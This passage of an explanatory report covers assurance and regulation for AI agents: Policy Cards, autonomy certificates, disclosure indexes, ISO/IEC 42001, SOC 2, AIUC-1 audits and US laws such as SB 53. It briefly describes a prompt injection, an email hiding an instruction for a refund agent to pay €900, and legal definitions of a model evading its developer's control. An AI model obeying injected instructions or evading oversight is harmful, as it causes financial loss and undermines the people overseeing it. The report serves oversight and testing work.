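| controls | Rules for particular actions, with any exceptions | MANAGE 1, 3 | 8 | Annex IV(3) |
| obligations | Things the agent must always do, such as recording consent | GOVERN 1, 2 | 7, 8 | Annex IV(3) |
| monitoring | What to log and for how long, warning thresholds, reviews | GOVERN 2, MEASURE 1, 2, MANAGE 2 | 8, 9, 10 | Annex IV(3), (4), (9), Article 72 |
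| kpis_thresholds | Performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review | MEASURE 1, MANAGE 1 | 9 | Annex IV(4) |
| change_management | Approval of changes and how to reverse them | MANAGE 3 | 8, 10 | Annex IV(6) |
| assurance_mapping | The labels that link the card to the frameworks | None | None | None |
| references | Related documents, such as model cards and risk assessments | GOVERN 1, MAP 1 | 7 | Annex IV(7), (8) |

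Each rule in the controls section specifies the actor, the action, its target, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation", which sends the decision to a person. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit. In a sample card for a medical triage agent, a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

A program called a validator then checks the file. According to Mavračić, it makes sure that:

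- every required section is present and there are no undefined ones
- identifiers and dates have the right format
- the card lists at least one failure serious enough to trigger an immediate review, and at least one label for each outside framework
- the card does not expire before it takes effect, and the company keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews
- the evidence the obligations call for matches what the monitoring section records
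- every rule uses one of the three permitted effects.

### A refund rule

Suppose an online shop in the EU wants its customer-service agent to give refunds of up to €100 by itself, within 14 days of delivery. The shop's compliance officer could write this rule:

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| id | AR-REFUND-SMALL |
| subject | agent |
| action | issue_refund |
| resource | order |
| condition | amount <= 100 AND days_since_delivery <= 14 |
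| effect | allow |
| evidence_required | order number, amount, delivery date |

Another rule would set the effect to "require_escalation" for amounts above €100.

A customer asks to return €80 headphones ten days after delivery. The agent requests the refund, and a gateway, a program between the agent and the payment system, looks up the order. The request meets the condition, so the gateway allows the refund and logs the rule, the amount and the order number. For a €140 coat, the gateway would hold the request until a manager approved it.

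If the compliance officer typed 7 instead of 14, the agent could no longer give some refunds that customers are entitled to, because online shoppers in the EU generally have 14 days after delivery to withdraw from a purchase. The validator would still accept the card. It doesn't check the card against consumer law, and in the shortened schema that Mavračić prints, a condition is just text. A misspelt field name would also pass.

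The rule can also be correct but incomplete. An agent could refund €300 in three payments of €100 unless the condition counts earlier refunds on the same order. The printed rules from the paper's sample card for a bank's payments agent also leave gaps. One rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to people the customer has paid before, and another escalates payments of 1,000 or more to new recipients. Neither applies to a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a familiar recipient, or of 500 to a new one. Mavračić prints only some of the card's rules, so others may cover these payments, but none of the checks listed above tests for gaps.

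Rules can also overlap. At the bank, a payment with a high risk score goes to a supervisor, and a payment from a customer who has failed the identity check is forbidden. If a payment meets both conditions, the outcome depends on which rule takes priority.

### Whether the card is binding and proves compliance

Mavračić calls Policy Cards "binding" and says they enable "verifiable compliance". Both claims need qualifying.

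A card can bind the agent in the technical sense if a gateway enforces it and the agent has no other route to the payment system. But the paper also describes agents that read the card and apply it themselves. In that case the card is closer to an instruction, which the agent may misunderstand or a malicious message may cause it to ignore. The file looks the same either way, so an auditor has to examine how the company installed it.

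The card is legally binding only if a contract or law requires the shop to follow it. Mavračić offers the materials for research and education, without warranty, and lists acceptance by regulators and standards bodies as future work.

"Verifiable compliance" could mean compliance with the card or with the law. An auditor can check compliance with the card by confirming which version was in force and comparing the logged actions with its rules. This is an improvement on having rules scattered across contracts and manuals. The check works only if the logs are complete and the facts in them come from a source other than the agent. If the agent reports that an item arrived ten days ago, the log will show a compliant refund even if that is false.

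*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) separates an agent's approved configuration from any particular run of it. The Policy Card belongs to the configuration, so a valid card does not prove what happened in a run. The bank's sample card sets a target of 1% over 30 days for payment attempts that violate the policy, although a few violations, such as paying someone under sanctions, trigger an immediate review. Mavračić presents sample cards that pass the validator but no measurements of how often an agent obeyed one.

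Compliance with the law is harder to establish, and the labels in the card don't help much. The label "ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8", for example, refers to the standard's whole chapter on operation. The validator accepts a card with only one label per framework, and it can't check whether the text beside a label meets the requirement. The mapping also omits points 2 and 5 of Annex IV, which cover how the developer built the system and how it manages risk, so a provider would have to document those elsewhere. The labels work best as an index that an auditor can use to decide where to start reading.

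### Autonomy levels and certificates

The managers' card records an agent's level of autonomy, which requires a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates them with an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

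| Level | User's role | How the agent would handle the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the user which literature to explore and whether the references are reliable |
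| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password or a decision it can't make alone, or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a simple one may run calculations all day without supervision. Developers therefore partly choose how autonomous an agent is, and they can be held to that choice.

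An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party issue it, such as a government agency like the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit like the evaluator METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

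An autonomy certificate is much stronger evidence than a card that the developer fills in, because someone else has tested the agent. The certificate would lapse when the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, though renewal could be quick for minor changes. Developers update agents often, so renewals could become a burden. Feng and colleagues don't explain how the issuer would find out about a change that the developer didn't disclose.

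To measure autonomy, they sketch an "assisted evaluation". A tester sets a success threshold *T* for a group of tasks. The agent first tries the tasks alone, and if it reaches *T* it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester runs the tasks again while a person or another AI system gives the agent approvals, as a level 4 user would. The help increases each round until the agent reaches *T*, which could take five rounds.

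This method is meant to separate autonomy from capability, but its threshold mixes them together again. A reckless agent that never consults anyone and does the tasks badly would miss *T* in the first round, and so might avoid the level 5 label that best describes its behaviour. An issuer would also need to test whether the agent stops and asks when it should.

A lower autonomy level is not always safer. Feng and colleagues describe a level 4 agent that can earn money by itself once its user clicks "approve". Its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that does the same without the click. Feng and colleagues also ask how to stop users from approving everything without reading it, but they don't offer an answer.

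The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to help companies classify their own agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes several scales in which the same number means different things, so a contract or certificate that says only "level 3" would be ambiguous. On one of these scales the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a consultant at level 3.

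### What developers publish about their agents

The A2A card is the only one of these documents with a good count. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two reviewers read all the cards, but did not test the agents, and judged that 27 had suspicious text and one had malicious text.

The count is probably too low for A2A as a whole. A public search can't reach the agents that many companies use on private networks, and the researchers' validator may have missed cards in the older format because it required all eight fields of version 1.0. The count is still small compared with the more than 150 organisations that support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, though an organisation can support A2A without publishing a card. A related format,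 the MCP Server Card, describes tools that agents can use. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that these cards and another kind of catalogue together appeared on fewer than 15 of the websites scanned.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of disclosure. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were widely used or otherwise significant and available to the public by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They also call these entries "agent cards", although outsiders write them.

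The safety fields were the most often empty. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (eight per agent).

| What the Index looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| A system card about the agent itself, rather than only its underlying model | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
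| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Support for A2A | 6 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

An empty field means the researchers found no public information. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private or shared them only with customers. The agents have also changed since the Index closed on 31 December 2025. In the previous edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so their figures don't show whether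 disclosure has improved.

The Index also shows why a single autonomy level may be hard to certify. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. Business platforms often worked at level 1 or 2 while an employee was designing an agent, then at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running. A platform's developer could not get one certificate for all the agents its customers might build, because each customer chooses the tools and decides which actions need approval.

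Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. The business platforms had the most missing safety information, at 66% of their fields, although they did have compliance documentation. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 among the compliance credentials for its Breeze agents and mentions a penetration test by an outside firm, but does not publish the test's method or results.

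## July 2025 to October 2026: audits and certificates for agents

A SOC 2 credential like HubSpot's shows that an accountant examined some of a company's controls, but not that anyone tried to trick the company's agents into misusing their tools. Since July 2025, buyers have been able to ask for AIUC-1, a certificate that includes such tests. It is available alongside two kinds of assurance that were not designed specifically for agents.

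| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | How an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope | A service provider's controls over a described system | A named agent and the controls around it |
| Criteria | Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, plus controls the organisation selects | The Trust Services Criteria for security, and up to four other categories | Requirements in six areas |
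| Who examines it | A certifier, normally an accredited one | A licensed accountant | The company AIUC, which tests the agent, and an auditor that AIUC has authorised |
| How long the result holds | Three years, with a shorter audit every year | Type 1 covers one date, and Type 2 covers a past period | Until the next yearly audit, with new tests every quarter |

All three are voluntary. None gives a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because that presumption depends on European harmonised standards. The online shop with the refund agent could seek any of them, and its customers would learn something different from each.

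### ISO/IEC 42001 and how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, appeared in December 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. Seven of its ten clauses contain requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What this could mean at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers | Include the refund agent or leave it out |
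| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Put the head of customer service in charge of the agent |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, set objectives | Identify the risk that the agent refuses refunds the law requires |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Train the managers who approve large refunds |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risks at intervals and after significant changes | Repeat the risk assessment when the model changes |
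| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits, report to top management | Count the wrong refunds each month |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Repair the rule that produced the wrong refunds |

An annex lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Under one control, the organisation should keep event logs at least while the system is in use. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or left out each one. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls, so a buyer will usually learn more from the statement than from the certificate.

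The standard sets no maximum rate of wrong refunds and does not list attacks that an agent must resist. An auditor could find that a shop met the standard even in a month when its agent overpaid fifty customers, as long as the shop noticed the failure, recorded it and dealt with the cause.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology. Under the general standard, the first audit has two stages. Auditors examine the organisation's documents and readiness, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each year between full audits. The certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems, since it could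 then have to audit its own advice.

An accreditation body in turn checks the certifier. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited the American accounting firm Aprio to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 from 24 April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). The British certifier BSI has three such accreditations, from American, Dutch and British bodies. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside check.

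### SOC 2 and a service provider's controls

SOC 2 stands for "System and Organization Controls 2". The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria and attestation standards that accountants apply. Many companies use software to gather the evidence, but Wisnieski (2026) explains in *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation* that the software can't replace the accountant's opinion.

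The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively, as Mondaq explains. The period it covers is often six or twelve months.

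Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a software vendor that requires two engineers to approve any change to a refund limit. For a Type 2 report, the accountant could select 25 changes from the past six months and look for both approvals. If four lacked an approval, the report would list them as exceptions. The accountant would not normally check whether the agent gave the right refunds. The anonymous site stateofai.pages.dev quotes guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output.

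The SOC 2 criteria now in force do not address AI specifically. They date from 2017, and the AICPA revised their "points of focus" in 2022. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* notes that the 2026 attestation proposals do not replace them. An accountant may still have to consider an agent if it is part of the service. For example, a KPMG training session covers how to treat AI in the system description, risk assessment and control monitoring.

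A draft of new criteria would go further. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that it adds points of focus on:

- AI governance and model monitoring
- manipulation of prompts and poisoning of data
- management of training data
- disclosure of AI-generated output
- risks from automated decisions.

The AICPA published the draft in October 2026 and will accept comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. Buyers may therefore not see many reports under them until 2028. Under the present criteria, points of focus help an auditor judge whether a company meets a criterion, but the company does not have to satisfy every point. If the AICPA keeps this approach, a company could still pass without a separate control against prompt manipulation.

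Two other drafts could affect reports on agents less directly. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA proposed new criteria in November 2026 for how a company describes its system. A reader needs that description to know whether an agent was in scope. In February 2026, the AICPA (2026) announced changes to the attestation standards, which it expected to adopt in 2027. It named sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as areas of growing demand, but not AI. By December 2026, none of the three drafts had changed what an accountant must do.

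### AIUC-1 and a particular agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, Fortune (2025) reported. It wanted to build insurance, audits and certification for companies that use agents. In September 2026, the consultant Neely reported in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that the company had raised $40 million.

Its standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas, which Sigman (2026) describes in *What is AIUC-1*. Each area suggests a question about the shop's agent.

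| Area | What it covers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Policies on customer data, access limits, leaks, unauthorised training | Can it see only the orders of the customer it is serving? |
| Security | Access controls, monitoring, attacks through prompts | Does it obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email? |
| Safety | Outside testing and human review of harmful output | Does it give dangerous advice about a faulty heater? |
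| Reliability | Invented facts ("hallucinations") and unauthorised use of tools | Does it make up a returns policy? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approvals, failure plans, checks on suppliers | Who takes over if it starts refunding everyone? |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks and threats to national security | Can a user turn it against other websites? |

The consultancy Cabahu's *axigetik* puts the standard at 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The software vendor Aguardic counts 49 active requirements, because AIUC merged two in early 2026. Because half of the controls are optional, two agents can both hold the certificate even though one has many protections that the other lacks.

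AIUC also updates the text every quarter. The second-quarter 2026 revision dealt with agents' permissions, third-party risks and the security of MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, according to the page *AIUC-1* on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology, but buyers then need to know which edition an agent met.

Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that AIUC has authorised, and describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit, typically those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. Then:

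1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies the gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company to fill them, for example by updating policies and adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC tests the agent in production against realistic attacks and other difficult situations.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard.

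When Schellman became the first authorised auditor, it explained that AIUC issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). The accounting firm Sensiba says the auditor must look at production code, configuration and logs, not just read policies. According to Cabahu's summary, auditors repeat the review of controls every year and the technical tests at least every quarter.

One test at the shop might use an email that asks for a €40 refund but contains a hidden instruction to pay €900. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. The model might follow the hidden instruction while the shop's gateway still blocks the payment. Unlike a test of the model alone, a test in production can reveal both facts.

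### What a test count can show

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to receive the AIUC-1 certificate, according to Aguardic. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for auditors, announced its certification in May, with Schellman as the auditor. In August, KPMG (2026) became the first Big Four accounting firm to have a certified agent, and it named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certificate holders. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, was certified in November.

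KPMG's certificate covers only one product, aIQ Capture. The product went through more than 900 technical tests, covering prompt injections, hallucinations and high-risk subjects. Schellman and Sensiba say a certification involves "thousands" of scenarios or prompts. These figures may use different units, because one scenario can involve several prompts, so ranking agents by them would be a mistake.

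An agent that passes all 900 of its tests could still fail in use. If the tests are independent and a random sample of the agent's real work, passing all *n* of them means that the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. With 900 tests, this is 0.33%, or one failure in 300 tasks. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a year could therefore fail more than 300 times.

AIUC's tests concentrate on attacks and difficult cases instead of sampling tasks at random. They are therefore better at finding weaknesses than ordinary use would be, but they don't yield an error rate for ordinary work. KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not how many the agent failed, either at first or in the end. A buyer comparing two agents needs those results and the severity of each failure.

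### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, cites the critic Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC partly modelled its standard on the ratings of one of those agencies, Moody's, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

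A further problem is that, in the process Sigman describes, AIUC helps a company fill its gaps and then tests the result. The consultancy ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 exists to prevent this kind of situation. In AIUC's favour, its help probably makes the company's agent safer, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. But AIUC must authorise that auditor, and the client chooses which auditor to use.

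AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they will lose money if certified agents cause losses. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, they present standards, audits and insurance as parts of a single business. Their argument has some merit, because a certifier that also pays claims has more at stake than one that only collects fees.

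The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers backed the first policy, which ElevenLabs bought in February 2026 to cover data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $100,000 for testing and certifying a doubtful agent, then sells a $10 million policy for $50,000. The premium assumes a 0.5% chance of a full claim each year, but the true chance is 2%, so the expected loss is $200,000. Ignoring its other costs, AIUC would lose $50,000 on average if it bore the whole loss, but would still profit if insurers took most of the loss and the same share of the premium.

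| | AIUC keeps all the risk | AIUC keeps a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| AIUC's share of the premium | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| AIUC's share of the expected loss | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected result | $50,000 loss | $85,000 profit |

In the first case, AIUC should refuse the certificate or demand improvements. In the second, AIUC makes money by issuing it, and the insurers behind the policy bear most of the cost. The insurers might notice after a few bad years and withdraw, which gives AIUC a longer-term reason to be careful. They could also examine AIUC's tests before putting up money. Either check would be useful, but the strictness would then come partly from the insurers, and the reply would hold only as far as they can judge the tests.

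The insurance is also optional. The vendor SafeBase (2026) describes cover of up to $50 million for risks such as hallucinations, data leaks and intellectual property infringement. If a certified company doesn't buy it, AIUC pays nothing when the agent fails, though its reputation may suffer. Even an insured agent can cause harm that never leads to a claim. A customer wrongly denied a €60 refund may not complain, and the standard's "society" area covers misuse whose victims may have no connection with the policyholder. AIUC has the clearest financial reason to prevent the losses its policies cover, but these are only some of the harms the standard addresses.

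The founders' argument is therefore plausible but insufficient. Better evidence would be the share of losses AIUC bears itself and a comparison of insurance claims from certified and uncertified agents. An independent accreditation body could also take over authorising auditors, as already happens with ISO/IEC 42001.

Demand for such insurance may grow in any case. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, which leaves gaps for specialists and start-ups. Trout finished the underlying research before joining AIUC as a research fellow.

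### How AIUC-1 spread

The AIUC-1 consortium, which helps develop the standard, grew from more than 60 security leaders in February 2026, according to Schellman's announcement, to more than 250 in August, according to KPMG's. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its certificate. Sensiba received full accreditation as an assessor from AIUC in November, according to Sensiba's press release (2026).

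BSI carries out what it calls the operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies and processes. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists three accreditations among the reasons to choose BSI. These accreditations concern ISO/IEC 42001, so they suggest that BSI knows how to run an audit but do not mean that an accreditation body has assessed its AIUC-1 work.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes secure computing, agreed to show AIUC-1 certificates in its public STAR Registry. A company already in the registry can add the AIUC-1 mark to its entry, as the customer-service company Ada has done (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, 2025). This makes certificates easier to find, but the Alliance relies on AIUC's certification and describes no new tests of its own. The Alliance also contributed to the standard, so the listing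 is not an independent endorsement.

The most significant supporter is the AICPA. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC on what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offer combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The combination is practical because the accountant can examine the vendor's general controls while AIUC tests the agent.

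The partnership did not change the SOC 2 criteria or the attestation standards, so an ordinary SOC 2 report still contains no AIUC-1 tests. But accountants who already serve software vendors could bring AIUC-1 to many more of them, and buyers may come to expect it alongside SOC 2. The AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, now also has an interest in AIUC-1's success, and its support does not settle the objection about AIUC's several roles.

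### When the agent changes

Suppose AIUC tests the shop's agent on 10 January and it passes. On 20 January the vendor switches to a newer model that is easier to fool with hidden instructions. If the next test is on 10 April, the shop will use the new model for about eleven weeks while relying on tests of the old one. Adding a tool could also make the test results outdated. An agent that could only read orders in January might be able to change delivery addresses in February.

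Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificate would lapse if the developer added a tool to the agent. Schellman and the Cloud Security Alliance describe AIUC-1's tests as quarterly, which is still much more frequent than the alternatives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certified organization must reassess its risks after a significant change, but its certifier may not return for a year. A SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June gives no assurance about a model introduced in July.

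Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the results of the latest quarterly test. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. It might submit a cautious agent that answers questions and leave out one that issues refunds. If its advertising implied that both had the certificate, the vendor could be making the kind of false claim that the Federal Trade Commission pursues.

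Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy AIUC-1 controls in the safety and society areas, which involve more judgement. For example, an auditor may accept a plan for reviewing harmful output even if the reviewers are too busy to follow it. Buyers should look most closely at the evidence in those areas. Zeltser also advises them to check for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since AIUC-1 covers the agent more than the organisation around it.

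### When the audit fails

A careful standard is of little use if auditors rush their work. Companies choose and pay their auditors for all three kinds of assurance, and they may prefer auditors who find fewer problems. Journal of Accountancy (2026), the AICPA's magazine, warned in April that technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports had raised concerns about credibility. Zeltser expects the same pressure on AIUC-1's auditors.

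Accountants have begun to respond. The AICPA has issued guidance on SOC 2 risks for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work (Journal of Accountancy). It is also considering how private equity and technology affect the rules on auditor independence (Cohn 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). In November 2026, Schellman's chief executive discussed who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the question is a fair one to ask about AIUC-1, because its auditors answer to AIUC.

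A certifier may not carry out the regular checks it promises. The privacy certifier TRUSTe told the public that it recertified websites every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, while the websites continued to display its seal. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Visitors who saw the seal could not easily tell which websites TRUSTe had checked that year.

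## September 2025 to late 2026: American statutes and federal review of models

No state or federal statute appears to regulate AI agents in general. American law mostly applies to them indirectly, much as the Federal Trade Commission used a general ban on deceptive practices in its case against TRUSTe. A company that uses an agent has to consult laws on contracts, harm, and the AI models that agents run on.

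The contract rules are the oldest. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under the Act, such programs can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms. Someone whose agent buys a plane ticket therefore can't escape the contract merely because no human clicked "buy". The Act has no rules on testing, identifying or logging agents.

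The newer laws concern AI more directly, and most of them give some role to a voluntary document.

| Law | Whom it covers | Role of voluntary documents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
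| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Developers and deployers of AI in Texas | Following a NIST framework can support a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used | None directly, but they may serve as evidence | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI | Following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have supported a defence | Replaced before it took effect |

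### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover the online shop with the refund agent. It also does not cover the vendor that built the agent on another company's model, unless the vendor used that much computing power itself.

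A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this information in a system card, as some developers already did voluntarily.

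SB 53 never mentions agents, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers some of the things they could do. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
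- a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition would cover an agent that stole $2 billion from bank accounts, but not one that wrongly refused a thousand refunds.

The law largely holds developers to what they have written themselves, and it sets no level of danger at which they must hold a model back. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

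Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to evade oversight, but the developer releases a model without the test. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though no California law requires that particular test. Falsely telling the public that the laboratory had done the test would be a further violation. Before SB 53, the attorney general might have pursued the false statement under consumer law, but the missed test would have been harder to punish.

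This arrangement gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because one that promises only to "consider" outside tests faces much less legal risk than one that promises to commission them. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

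Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and outsiders will often have no way of knowing that a company skipped a test. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, a feature that the Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed among the law's main benefits. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section names only large developers.

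### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, as in California. From January 2027, a developer that breaks a single commitment in its framework could therefore violate both states' laws.

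According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The more important difference may be who can change the rules. The Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could use this power to specify what a framework must contain, which would leave less room for vague promises. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

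### Defences in Texas and California

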